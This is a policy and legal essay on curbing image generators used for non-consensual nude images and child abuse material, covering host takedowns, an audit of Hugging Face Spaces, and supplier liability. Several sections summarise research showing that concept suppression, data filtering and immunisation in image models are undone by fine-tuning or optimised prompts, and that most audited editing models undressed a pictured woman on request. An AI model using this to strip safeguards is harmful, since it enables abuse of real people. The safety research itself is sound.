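Small open-source developers are less likely to be authorised to test their models, but they have more need to, because they can't recall a model after release and have to find its failures beforehand. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) opens with the hypothetical arrest of a researcher who has published a model and a programmer who has founded a start-up. Such developers could be questioned about output they were never allowed to test for.

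Journalists can investigate tools that make sexual images of adults more easily than tools that make CSAM. A reporter can check whether an undressing website works by uploading her own photograph. She can't test whether it also accepts photographs of children, so that investigation depends on an authorised body or the police. Requiring advance authorisation also suits reporting poorly, because a journalist may be investigating a company that the government has authorised, or the government's own supervision of that company.

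### Exemption by authorisation or by activity

An exemption by activity protects more people, and it has worked reasonably well for security research. The 2017 exemptions and the American exception apply to anyone whose conduct meets the conditions, without waiting for a minister's approval. The harm from a mistake is also limited, because if a dishonest researcher claims to be disclosing a flaw, officials can ask which manufacturer he told and whether it issued a fix.

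CSAM is a harder case, since the material itself is illegal and offenders have a reason to claim that they are researchers. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer said that he had collected indecent images of children for academic research. The English court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possession but expected courts to be sceptical of the claim. It also held that deliberately copying an image counts as making one, and that a legitimate reason is no defence to making. A researcher who relies on an exemption defined by activity may therefore learn only at trial whether he qualifies. Authorisation settles this beforehand and lets officials require secure storage and prompt deletion.

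This argument supports requiring authorisation for deliberate attempts to produce CSAM. It doesn't support requiring it for testing with photographs of consenting adults, which harms nobody, or for testers who produce an illegal image by accident and report it at once. Testers in both situations need a defence based on what they did, because they can't be expected to hold a licence.

A short list of authorised testers also can't keep up with the number of models. Volunteers publish adapters and altered versions of open-weight models every day, and a few organisations could examine only the most popular. AISI acknowledges that checks on a base model before release "cannot fully prevent misuse".

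## Removing models from hosting sites after release

After a developer or volunteer publishes a model or an adapter, the websites that store the files have most of the remaining control. A host can't delete or change copies on other people's computers, but it decides what visitors to its site can find and download.

### What a host controls

A host can refuse a file at upload, delete it later, hide it from search, or restrict it to users who have proved their identity. Refusal is the most effective, because nobody has yet downloaded the file from the site, but it is hard to do well. A moderator can see what a photograph shows, but a weights file is a long list of numbers, and the only sure way to learn what a model draws is to run it. Moderators therefore rely on the file's name, its description and the sample pictures posted with it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied how sites handled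 several early disputes, consider models unusually hard to moderate because they can contain unlawful content and are also open-ended tools.

Deleting a model file stops new downloads from that page. If somebody uploads an identical copy, the host can recognise it by its digital fingerprint, but this doesn't catch altered versions. Hiding a file makes it harder to find by browsing, but anyone with the link can still download it. Identity checks deter people who fear being traced, although a verified user can still pass the file to many others.

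Hosts have much more power over apps. Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models, lets users build "Spaces", small apps that let visitors use a model in their browser without installing anything. A Space that runs on the company's machines is a hosted generator, and if the company deletes it, everyone loses access at once. Someone could rebuild the app at home from the published weights, but only with a suitable computer and some skill.

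### The audit of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published an audit of these Spaces, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). According to the audit, the site then held over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. The audit included three separate tests.

Researchers collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample, only 3%, or about 15, had any visible check on the generated pictures, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photograph. A code review can't detect safeguards trained into the model itself, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

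To test the first of these problems, the researchers identified the models behind the nine Spaces that the site ranked highest for image editing and asked each to undress a woman in a picture. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. They made one plain request, without trying to trick the models, and seven of the nine complied. Nine is a small sample, but these were the tools a visitor would see first.

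To learn what visitors wanted, the researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise the Spaces for sexual content. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. About 790 of the submissions (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor.

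Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because a Space marketed for nudity would attract more such requests. That is right about marketed Spaces, but the figure may be too high for ordinary image-editing Spaces. People whom mainstream services have refused have more reason to try an unknown tool than people who want a background removed, which many other tools can do. Users who got an error message may also have reworded their requests and been counted twice. The researchers also did not know how many of the people in the pictures were real. Even so, several hundred attempts in a week on new, unadvertised apps are strong evidence of demand.

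Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people. Bouchaud and Semenzin conclude that the great majority involved ordinary people or pictures of people who may not exist.

### How Hugging Face and governments responded

Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, described the company's reply to the audit in a letter to the company (2026), citing a report in the magazine *Wired*. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem, but said it was not technically able to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform.

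This may well be true, since thousands of developers write their own Spaces and there may be no common point at which the company could inspect every picture. But it could test the apps as a visitor would. An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically and identifies Spaces that can produce NCII. The company could then suspend those Spaces until their developers added a filter. Testing Spaces for CSAM in this way would be illegal in most countries.

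The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* gives the case for leaving hosts alone. A repository doesn't build undressing tools or sell them for that purpose, and a rule that held it responsible for its users' behaviour would also cover any site that stores computer code. On this view, safeguards belong in the model and in the law. This is a reasonable defence of storing files, but it is much weaker for Spaces, where the host's own machines may be making the pictures. The article also wrongly describes the 3% as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. It is the share whose developers had added a filter themselves.

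Hassan asked how many Spaces could make such images and how many the company had removed, and set a deadline of 20 August. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

The European Commission said on 30 July that it was examining the findings, and pointed to the EU's platform law and to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect (Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). When the ban on undressing tools began to apply on 2 December, the Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they kept such apps from spreading. It did not send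 one to Hugging Face. The Commission began with the services through which most people find apps, which makes sense for apps but leaves out the place where developers get the models.

### Adapters of real people

Editing tools need only one photograph of the victim. Before they were good, people who wanted fakes of a particular woman usually trained an adapter on pictures of her, and many then shared it. To count these files, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) analysed their descriptions and other public data on Hugging Face and Civitai, another large model-sharing site. It found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

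People also use adapters for fan art and parody, so not all of these files were used to make NCII, though many uploaders signalled a sexual purpose. Download counts also don't measure how many people used the adapters or how many images they made, because one user may download hundreds and never use most of them, or make thousands of images with a single adapter.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban was a private capability rule, because it covered any adapter that reproduced a real face, whatever the uploader meant to do with it. This made it simple to apply, since moderators didn't have to decide whether a gallery of film posters disguised an adapter's real purpose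 or whether the person depicted had consented. But it also removed harmless adapters, including those that people had made of themselves.

Users had time to save copies. Within about two months, more than 5,000 of the banned models were back online at Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in seven of the 35,000 in the earlier count. The comparison is rough, because the two counts used different methods and the 5,000 covers only what reporters could find on one site, but it suggests that most of the banned files did not promptly reappear on the most obvious alternative site. Nobody has published a count of private archives.

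Hugging Face was slower to act than the first host. In July 2025, Transformer sent it the addresses of particular models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and the company removed some of them but left others online. A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin still found models on the site that were built specifically to undress people.

Payment companies could influence Civitai because its users paid by card. They have less influence over Hugging Face, which sells mainly to businesses and has investors such as Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and none over a volunteer who pays for an archive himself. No court reviews payment companies' decisions about what a site may carry, and they can press a site to remove lawful material as easily as abusive material.

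### A model withdrawn in 2024

In August 2024, Runway deleted the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early and very widely used open image model, along with everything else it had published on the site. It gave no public reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported finding more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which the model's training data came.

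Programs that fetched the model from the old address stopped working, but other users soon uploaded a copy to the same site under a new address. Most people only had to change a line in a settings file. Thousands of adapters and altered versions worked as before because they depended on the model's design, not on the page.

The company could remove the model from its own page, but it couldn't stop the model from circulating because the licence let anyone who had a copy share it. Hugging Face could have taken down the new copies but didn't. Doing so would also have cut off the many artists and researchers who were using the model lawfully. An adapter made to generate nude images of a named woman has no comparable body of lawful users, so a host would lose much less by deleting it.

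### What the law requires of hosts

Under the UK government's published text of section 66K, a host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know at upload that the file was a generator of intimate images and promptly removes it, or disables access to it, on finding out. The section accompanies the offence of supplying such a generator and covers any provider of "a service that is made available by means of the internet", which includes model-sharing sites. Section 46B, also in the government's text, contains the same rule for CSAM generators and takes effect with the offence it accompanies.

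A host's exemption from liability depends on what it actually knew. An ordinary person accused of supplying a CSAM generator has to prove that he had no cause to suspect what the file was, but a host with good reason for suspicion keeps its protection until it knows. A host that checks uploads may be worse off in one respect than a host that never looks, which stays protected until someone complains. If a moderator recognises an upload as a forbidden generator but approves it by mistake or out of indifference, the host knew from the start, and removing the file later doesn't restore the exemption.

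The exemption is harder to apply to Spaces, because it covers "storing information provided by a user", and running an app and returning its pictures is arguably more than storage. The offence extends to supplying a service, so a prosecutor could argue that a host which knowingly keeps an undressing app running on its own computers is supplying one. The host would answer that it only rents out the machine and the user supplies the app.

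The EU's Digital Services Act follows a similar principle for hosts of every kind. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about it and acts "expeditiously" once it does. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, but a host doesn't lose its protection by choosing to look for illegal material. Hosts must let anyone report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal analysis. Larger sites must also suspend users who frequently upload obviously illegal material.

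A host's duty to remove a file depends on the file being illegal under some other law. A woman who finds an adapter that generates images of her on a model-sharing site can report it, but the host may reply that the EU ban covers AI systems and that an adapter isn't one. Few moderators could settle that without legal analysis, so her report may not give the host the knowledge that triggers its duty. In England, the file is easier to deal with if its uploader illustrated it with nude samples, because supplying the file is then probably a crime.

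Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU rules for leaving victims to find and report the material themselves. They also note that platforms have no fixed deadline for removing it, and that the strongest duties apply only to the largest services. These are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. A model-sharing site can be very important to people who make undressing apps while having far fewer visitors than that.

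### Whether removal reduces misuse

Gomes argues that restricting access to open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can check what they do. He cites the smuggling of restricted AI chips and employees' use of chatbots their companies have forbidden. Spyware vendors similarly moved offices to escape licensing. None of this evidence concerns image generators, and although it shows that some users switch to other channels, it doesn't measure how many give up.

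Similarly, Shultz (2026) writes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that the people who make sexual deepfakes "moved into the shadows" after several large public collections were closed or seized. These included the biggest forum of its kind, which shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts that closure as progress against the spread of fakes but describes undressing tools as no less entrenched than two years before. The forum distributed finished videos, so closing it could hardly have stopped anyone from making new pictures.

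Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing, but people who can't find one may be able to use an ordinary face-swapping app instead. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, found that 70% of the general face-swapping apps they audited lacked safeguards against such use.

Researchers have better measurements of another illegal online trade, in which services knock websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied what happened when police in several countries seized many of these services' web addresses in two waves, beginning in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but they had lost 80–90% of their visitors. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after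 the first wave and was back to normal within about six weeks. It hardly changed after the second wave.

The seizures badly hurt the individual sites, but the harm they were meant to prevent soon returned because customers found other suppliers. Undressing websites are a similar business, so seizing them would probably have a similar effect. An adapter is a harder target because everyone who has a copy can keep using it without a supplier. But it is also harder to replace than a supplier of attacks, because an adapter made to depict one woman won't depict another. Deleting it from the only public page may protect the woman it depicts for a long time if few people have a copy, but if it has been downloaded thousands of times, deletion mainly spares her from new users.

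Small obstacles seem to deter casual users. The number of pictures from Grok dropped sharply when X limited the feature to paying customers. A teenager who wants a nude picture of a classmate is probably a casual user too, and he may give up if the first few tools he tries refuse, whereas a committed offender will already have the files he needs. A host that suspends undressing Spaces is therefore likely to prevent more abuse than one that deletes old weights, because people without skill or equipment can use the Spaces but not the weights.

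Search engines can undo some of the benefit of removal. More than a month after authorities seized one prolific deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google. These listings no longer lead to the pictures, but they still connect a woman's name to them and show anyone searching that they exist. Shultz and colleagues found such listings for 26 members of the European Parliament, and want search engines to drop every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. Search engines would not have to judge whether the site is illegal, since the authorities would already have done so.

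## Requiring safeguards before an image model is released

Hosts can act only on files that somebody has already published, but developers can act earlier. The EU ban requires providers to do so, with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if their systems could foreseeably produce NCII or CSAM. Recital 12, an explanatory note reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists examples of these safeguards, most of which work only while the provider runs the model.

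| Safeguard in recital 12 | What it acts on | What happens after somebody downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The training pictures | Its effect stays in the weights, though fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Refusal training | The weights | Its effect stays in the weights, though fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Safe prompt design, runtime prompt guardrails | The user's request | The user can leave them out |
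| Output controls, content classification and filtering | The finished picture | The user can remove them |
| Usage restrictions | The user's contract | The licence still forbids abuse, but nobody can close an account |
| Abuse detection | The operator's records | Nobody but the user has any records |
| Notice and action | Complaints | A host can delete its own copy but not the users' copies |

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards, but a developer loses both when it releases a model openly. These are examples of what safeguards "could include", so a developer may also use other methods, such as training the model to resist later modification.

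### Cleaning the training data

Removing CSAM from the training pictures is not enough to stop an image model from generating it, because the model can combine things it learned separately. Two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

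Early efforts to clean training data were crude. The makers of the LAION-5B dataset had searched it for CSAM using keywords and the digital fingerprints of known images, but they missed the images that Stanford researchers reported in 2023. LAION then withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the next year. It had also scored each picture for how likely it was to be sexual, and in 2022 Stability AI used these scores to exclude the most explicit pictures from the training set for its next open model. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, users complained about badly drawn bodies, and the company loosened it within weeks. Researchers later showed that models trained on filtered data could still produce explicit pictures.

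Such cases do not clearly show how much cleaning the training data achieved, because the models also differed in other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect by training the same image generator from scratch several times and changing only the training set. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images, and used classifiers to judge the results.

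A classifier flagged 1.2% of the original 7.9 million training pictures as unsafe. The model trained on all of them produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the model trained without the flagged ones, a reduction of about a fifth. Removing the flagged pictures did not measurably reduce quality. The two models scored 28.1 and 27.9 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. With the 1,000 harmless prompts, both models produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so the removal made a difference only when somebody was trying to get such pictures.

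The researchers also tried to reduce the remaining 16.6%. Discarding every training picture flagged by any of four classifiers lowered it to 13.6%. Keeping the original cleaned set but replacing the text encoder (the component that turns the user's words into numbers) with one trained to unlearn unsafe content lowered it to 9.6%. They attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine safe parts into an unsafe picture.

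"Unsafe" in this study covers nine categories, including violence, weapons and self-harm. The researchers could not legally test for CSAM. The contents of the training set affected nudity and sexual content more than the other categories, so the effect on sexual pictures alone may be larger than a fifth.

Fine-tuning unintentionally removed much of the benefit. The researchers trained each model further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The cleaned model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the uncleaned model's rate before fine-tuning. The cleaned model was still safer than the other models after the same fine-tuning. One plausible reason for the increase is that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, and classifiers flag realistic pictures more often.

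### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested the nonprofits' recommendation by removing pictures of children from the training set. They then tried to make the model draw a child wearing glasses, using the glasses as a harmless substitute for sexual content.

They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. In a training set of billions, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

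The researchers then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the output. Filtering lowered the chance that any one attempt would succeed, but users can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the filtered models, 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of at least one success, which corresponds to a success rate of only about 22% per attempt. The children in the pictures also looked about seven years older, around 15 on average, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

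Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children undid nearly all of this. The models then needed the same number of attempts as the unfiltered model, or one more, and over half of the age difference disappeared. When the researchers instead trained models to depict one particular child, filtering made no significant difference, so it may do little to protect victims whose classmates already have photographs of them.

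A perfect filter would not have solved the problem either. To simulate one, the researchers used a model finished before a certain Pokémon character was released. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning, the model drew it wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 pictures.

Filtering had little effect on overall picture quality, but one filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and the filtered models were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Their conclusion about open models holds for people willing to fine-tune, but someone who runs the published weights unchanged still gets a weaker tool, unless a volunteer has already posted a fine-tuned version.

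### Suppressing a concept in a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers also adjust finished ones. For an image generator, the closest equivalent of refusal training is changing the weights to suppress a concept such as nudity.

Let *ε*(*c*) be the noise that a generator predicts when the user asks for the concept *c*, and *ε*(∅) the noise it predicts when the request is empty. The difference *ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅) is the direction in which the request pulls the picture. In one common method, the developer trains the model to respond to a request for *c* with this prediction instead:

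*ε*(∅) − *λ*[*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)]

The positive number *λ* sets the suppression strength. The request now pushes the picture away from the concept, while other requests should work much as before.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether suppression lasts. They suppressed guns in an open image model using six existing methods and a new one of their own, then fine-tuned each version on four pictures of a dog. One of their tests used prompts that a program had optimised to get round the suppression. These are the shares of attempts that still produced a gun in that test:

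| Method | Before fine-tuning | After training an adapter on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, an older method | 20% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing, the best existing method before fine-tuning | 10% | 40% |
| ResAlign, designed to survive fine-tuning | 36% | 36% |
| The researchers' new method | 10% | 18% |

ResAlign remained effective in this test, but its figure rose to 56% with another kind of fine-tuning. The new method leaves unchanged the parts of the network that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes and stores the suppression elsewhere. Picture quality was similar across the methods before fine-tuning. The researchers were testing their own method, and they concede that neither it nor its rivals can guarantee anything against a user who trains the model on the suppressed concept itself, as an abuser would.

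Suppression of nudity is harder to measure than suppression of guns. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, a widely used detector, often mistakes censored or non-explicit pictures for nudity. Li and colleagues used NudeNet to compare how much nudity each method left in 4,703 pictures. Studies that rely on the detector may therefore understate how well suppression works.

Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes a test on a more recent open model that had been given a safety edit without its developers' involvement. Of 43 pictures that reviewers had labelled safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after fine-tuning. The sample is small, and not all 12 necessarily became unsafe.

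### Training a model to resist modification

In 2022 a group at Stanford proposed "self-destructing models", which would be hard to adapt to a harmful task but remain useful for other tasks. In the published version, *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued that capability rules could not prevent harmful adaptation. Their example was a 2020 American export control on software for finding objects in satellite images, which applied only to programs that met four detailed technical criteria. Later work had shown that a general, openly available model could be adapted to analyse satellite images without such a program.

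To make a model resist fine-tuning for a forbidden task, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how well it works, and changes the starting weights so that it works less well. The developer repeats this many times while training the model to stay good at permitted tasks. The goal is to make the attack require so many resources that the attacker would do better to train a new model. Henderson and colleagues tried this on a small language model, which could still learn to classify people's professions but was largely useless for identifying their gender.

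Researchers have since extended the idea, now usually called immunisation, to image generators. *GIFT* (2025) presents a method, tested on objects, art styles and sexual content, that aims to preserve the model's ability to generate everything else.

Immunisation can fail when a real attack differs from the one simulated in training. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunisation methods on image generation and image classification, changing one aspect of the attack at a time, such as the data or the training settings. Even simple changes substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the immunised model relearned the forbidden ability nearly as well as an ordinary one. The image generation tests covered imitation of five artists' styles, so they do not directly measure resistance to sexual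 content. But a developer who immunises a model against sexual fine-tuning also has to guess what attackers will do, and attackers can keep trying after the developer has finished.

None of these experiments tested a video generator, although most of the growth in the IWF's 2025 figures was in video.

### What developers do before release

When the German developer Black Forest Labs published the weights of an image-editing model in June 2025, it said that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data, worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM, and fine-tuned the model several times to suppress abusive output. Outside testers had then tried to elicit CSAM and NCII. The company also required anyone running the model to use filters or review the output by hand. It said that the model resisted abuse better than similar open models, but its statement didn't include the test results,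 so outsiders can't tell how much better.

Friedrich, who works for the company, and his colleagues compared 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. They suggest that developers filter sexual content and pay less attention to other unsafe content. They also note that a model can meet its developer's policy, which may cover only illegal material such as CSAM and NCII, and still count as unsafe by a broader definition.

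Some developers evidently do much less, since most of the editing tools in AI Forensics' audit undressed a woman in a picture when plainly asked to. A developer could run the same check in an afternoon with an AI-generated picture of an adult.

### What "adequate" could mean for open weights

Safeguards only have to withstand attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", so an open model developer's obligations depend on which changes count as significant. If removing a filter from the accompanying program counts, a developer could comply with the law by publishing a model that can generate any image and adding a filter to the program. The duty would then be almost meaningless for open-weight models.

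If removing a filter does not count as a significant change to a model, but fine-tuning it or adding an adapter does, regulators would judge the weights alone. Developers would then have to clean their training data or suppress concepts in the model, and the experiments suggest that both methods reduce unwanted output from an unmodified model.

If loading someone else's adapter also counts as insignificant, probably no developer could comply while publishing a model that can generate realistic images of people, because none of the measures reliably survives adaptation. That would come close to a capability rule against open image generators, which the legislators do not seem to have intended. The most workable reading seems to be to judge the weights alone, without adapters, though this leaves adapters to other rules.

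To be "adequate" under recital 12, safeguards have to match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" abusive output. A developer could use the best available method and still fail if it does not reduce abusive output enough.

Creţu and colleagues offer a strict standard. Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be the time an attacker needs to adapt the model, *t*<sub>2</sub> the time to make and check one picture, and *Q* the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. The model is secure against that attacker if *t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>*Q* is at least a very long time that the developer chooses, such as 20 years. A hosted generator can meet this standard by making *Q* enormous. The developer of an open model would have to make *t*<sub>1</sub> comparable to the time needed to train a new model from scratch, and nobody has shown how to do that.

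A regulator could instead ask how much less abusive output a model produces with a safeguard than without it, both as released and after routine fine-tuning on harmless images. Testing after fine-tuning matters because volunteers who train a model on pictures of dogs or landscapes may unknowingly weaken its safeguards, then share the result. Developers could do most of this testing with adult nudity, which avoids the legal problem of generating CSAM.

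Even a good standard for new models would not affect those already released. Henderson and colleagues note that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. The same is true of safeguards, because people frustrated by a new model can go back to an older one. The benefit will therefore be small at first and grow only as the older models come to look dated.

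## Liability for making or supplying a harmful tool

Safeguards help only if the developer wants them to work. Some people make or sell a tool because others will abuse it, and a supply offence makes this a crime while leaving the tool lawful for everyone else. Legislators wrote such offences for hacking tools more than fifteen years ago, so courts have had time to interpret them.

### Three laws on hacking tools

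The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), also called the Budapest Convention, is the main international treaty on computer crime. Article 6 requires states to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program if it is "designed or adapted primarily" for a computer offence, such as breaking into a system, and the maker or supplier intends somebody to use it for one. Possessing such a program with that intent is also a crime. The article exempts authorised testing, so penetration testers don't need a licence. States may opt out of the rules on programs, but not of the rule against selling stolen passwords.

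Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to "any article", including any program or data, regardless of what it was designed for. It punishes people who make or supply an article intending it for a computer crime, and people who supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years. Read literally, the words about belief could cover a company that sells a security-testing product and expects some copies to reach criminals. Guidance for prosecutors reduces this risk by telling them to consider whether the developer made the program mainly for crime, and whether the program has legitimate sales channels and many legitimate users, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

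Germany's offence, section 202c of its criminal code, took effect in August 2007 and covers programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer crimes. The law alarmed security researchers, and the developer of a Mac program for testing wireless networks ended the project that summer, citing it as the reason. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argued that a program has no purpose of its own, because the purpose depends on who uses it and in what situation.

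In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints by a manager at a security company, a computer science professor and a Linux user. It held that a program's purpose is the one the developer had when writing or modifying it, and that this intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising and sales that clearly aim at illegal use. Even if a program is especially suitable for crime, that is not enough to establish a criminal purpose.

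The professor gave his students network scanners, which anyone could also download from his homepage, and he knew that a few students had misused them. The court found that he faced no risk of prosecution because the scanners were dual-use. The manager's case was harder because his staff also collected real malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written the malware for crime, but held that the staff were not preparing a crime, because their clients had agreed to the tests. It dismissed all three complaints because none of the complainants risked prosecution under the law.

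The German ruling gave researchers more certainty than the export control on intrusion software, which still covers testing products. But prosecutors have to prove what a developer intended, and developers rarely write that down.

### How prosecutors show purpose

The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking software, so prosecutors charge suppliers with conspiring in or aiding their customers' crimes. In 2017 they charged Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who had written NanoCore, a $25 program for controlling other people's computers remotely. It could record keystrokes, copy stored passwords and switch on a webcam.

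Huddleston had a plausible defence. In The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, he said he had written NanoCore for school administrators, support firms and parents. He forbade illegal use, disabled the copies of customers he caught hacking, and at one point removed the functions for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes, which annoyed buyers. Criminals then spread pirated copies that he couldn't disable. Researchers who examined the code found nothing that disproved his account.

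Huddleston had announced his program and supported its users on a forum for hackers. He also ran a licensing service, Net Seal, which other sellers used to collect payments and block pirated copies. According to the indictment quoted in Krebs on Security (2017), one of these sellers made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston while distributing a keystroke recorder that customers used to break into more than 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon, a researcher who studied the forum, told Krebs that Huddleston had "a significant financial incentive to play ignorant".

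Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 and admitted that he intended his products for malicious use. Cluley's *NanoCore's author didn't hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway* quotes his lawyers, who accepted that he broke the law by marketing the program where buyers would probably misuse it. The judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. The scale of the harm is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* reports tens of thousands of computers infected or targeted, while the local prosecutors' release gives more than 100,000.

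A similar case shows more clearly what prosecutors look for. Colton Grubbs sold a remote-control program called LuminosityLink to more than 6,000 people for $39.99 each, or about $240,000. He described it as a tool for system administrators. In his *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 2018), he admitted knowing that many of his customers were breaking into computers. He also admitted that his advertising stressed secret installation and evading antivirus software, that he privately answered customers' questions about controlling victims' machines undetected, and that he recruited at least 19 volunteers to help with support. The court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

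Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether this evidence was enough. Before Huddleston's plea, the law professor James Grimmelmann told The Daily Beast that suppliers of dual-use technology are rarely criminally liable unless they clearly intend to promote the criminal use. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Krebs that he didn't read the charges as making it illegal to sell remote-control software.

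Prosecuting a supplier can also lead police to the users. After the FBI caught a co-creator of Blackshades, another remote-control program, he cooperated, and police in the United States and Europe arrested about a hundred of its users. Unlike a seller, someone who posts a free file usually has no customer records.

### A testing product and its stolen copies

Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product made by the American company Fortra, gives its user much the same control over a computer as NanoCore did. Fortra vets buyers and charges thousands of dollars per user, so criminals steal the software instead. Ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years.

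Nobody has prosecuted Fortra, and the company itself pursues people who use pirated copies of its Cobalt Strike software. In March 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations persuaded a federal court in New York to let them disrupt servers running pirated copies. Microsoft had linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations. The companies relied partly on copyright law, so they didn't have to prove each break-in. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593 within a week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. Attacks may not have fallen as much, because the figure is Fortra's own and some attackers have switched to other tools.

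This approach suits a tool that depends on a server, since investigators can find the server by scanning the internet. They cannot find a pirated or modified image generator on a home computer this way. A developer who releases open weights under a licence that forbids abuse might in theory sue a user who breaks it, but would first have to learn of the abuse. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled.

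### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

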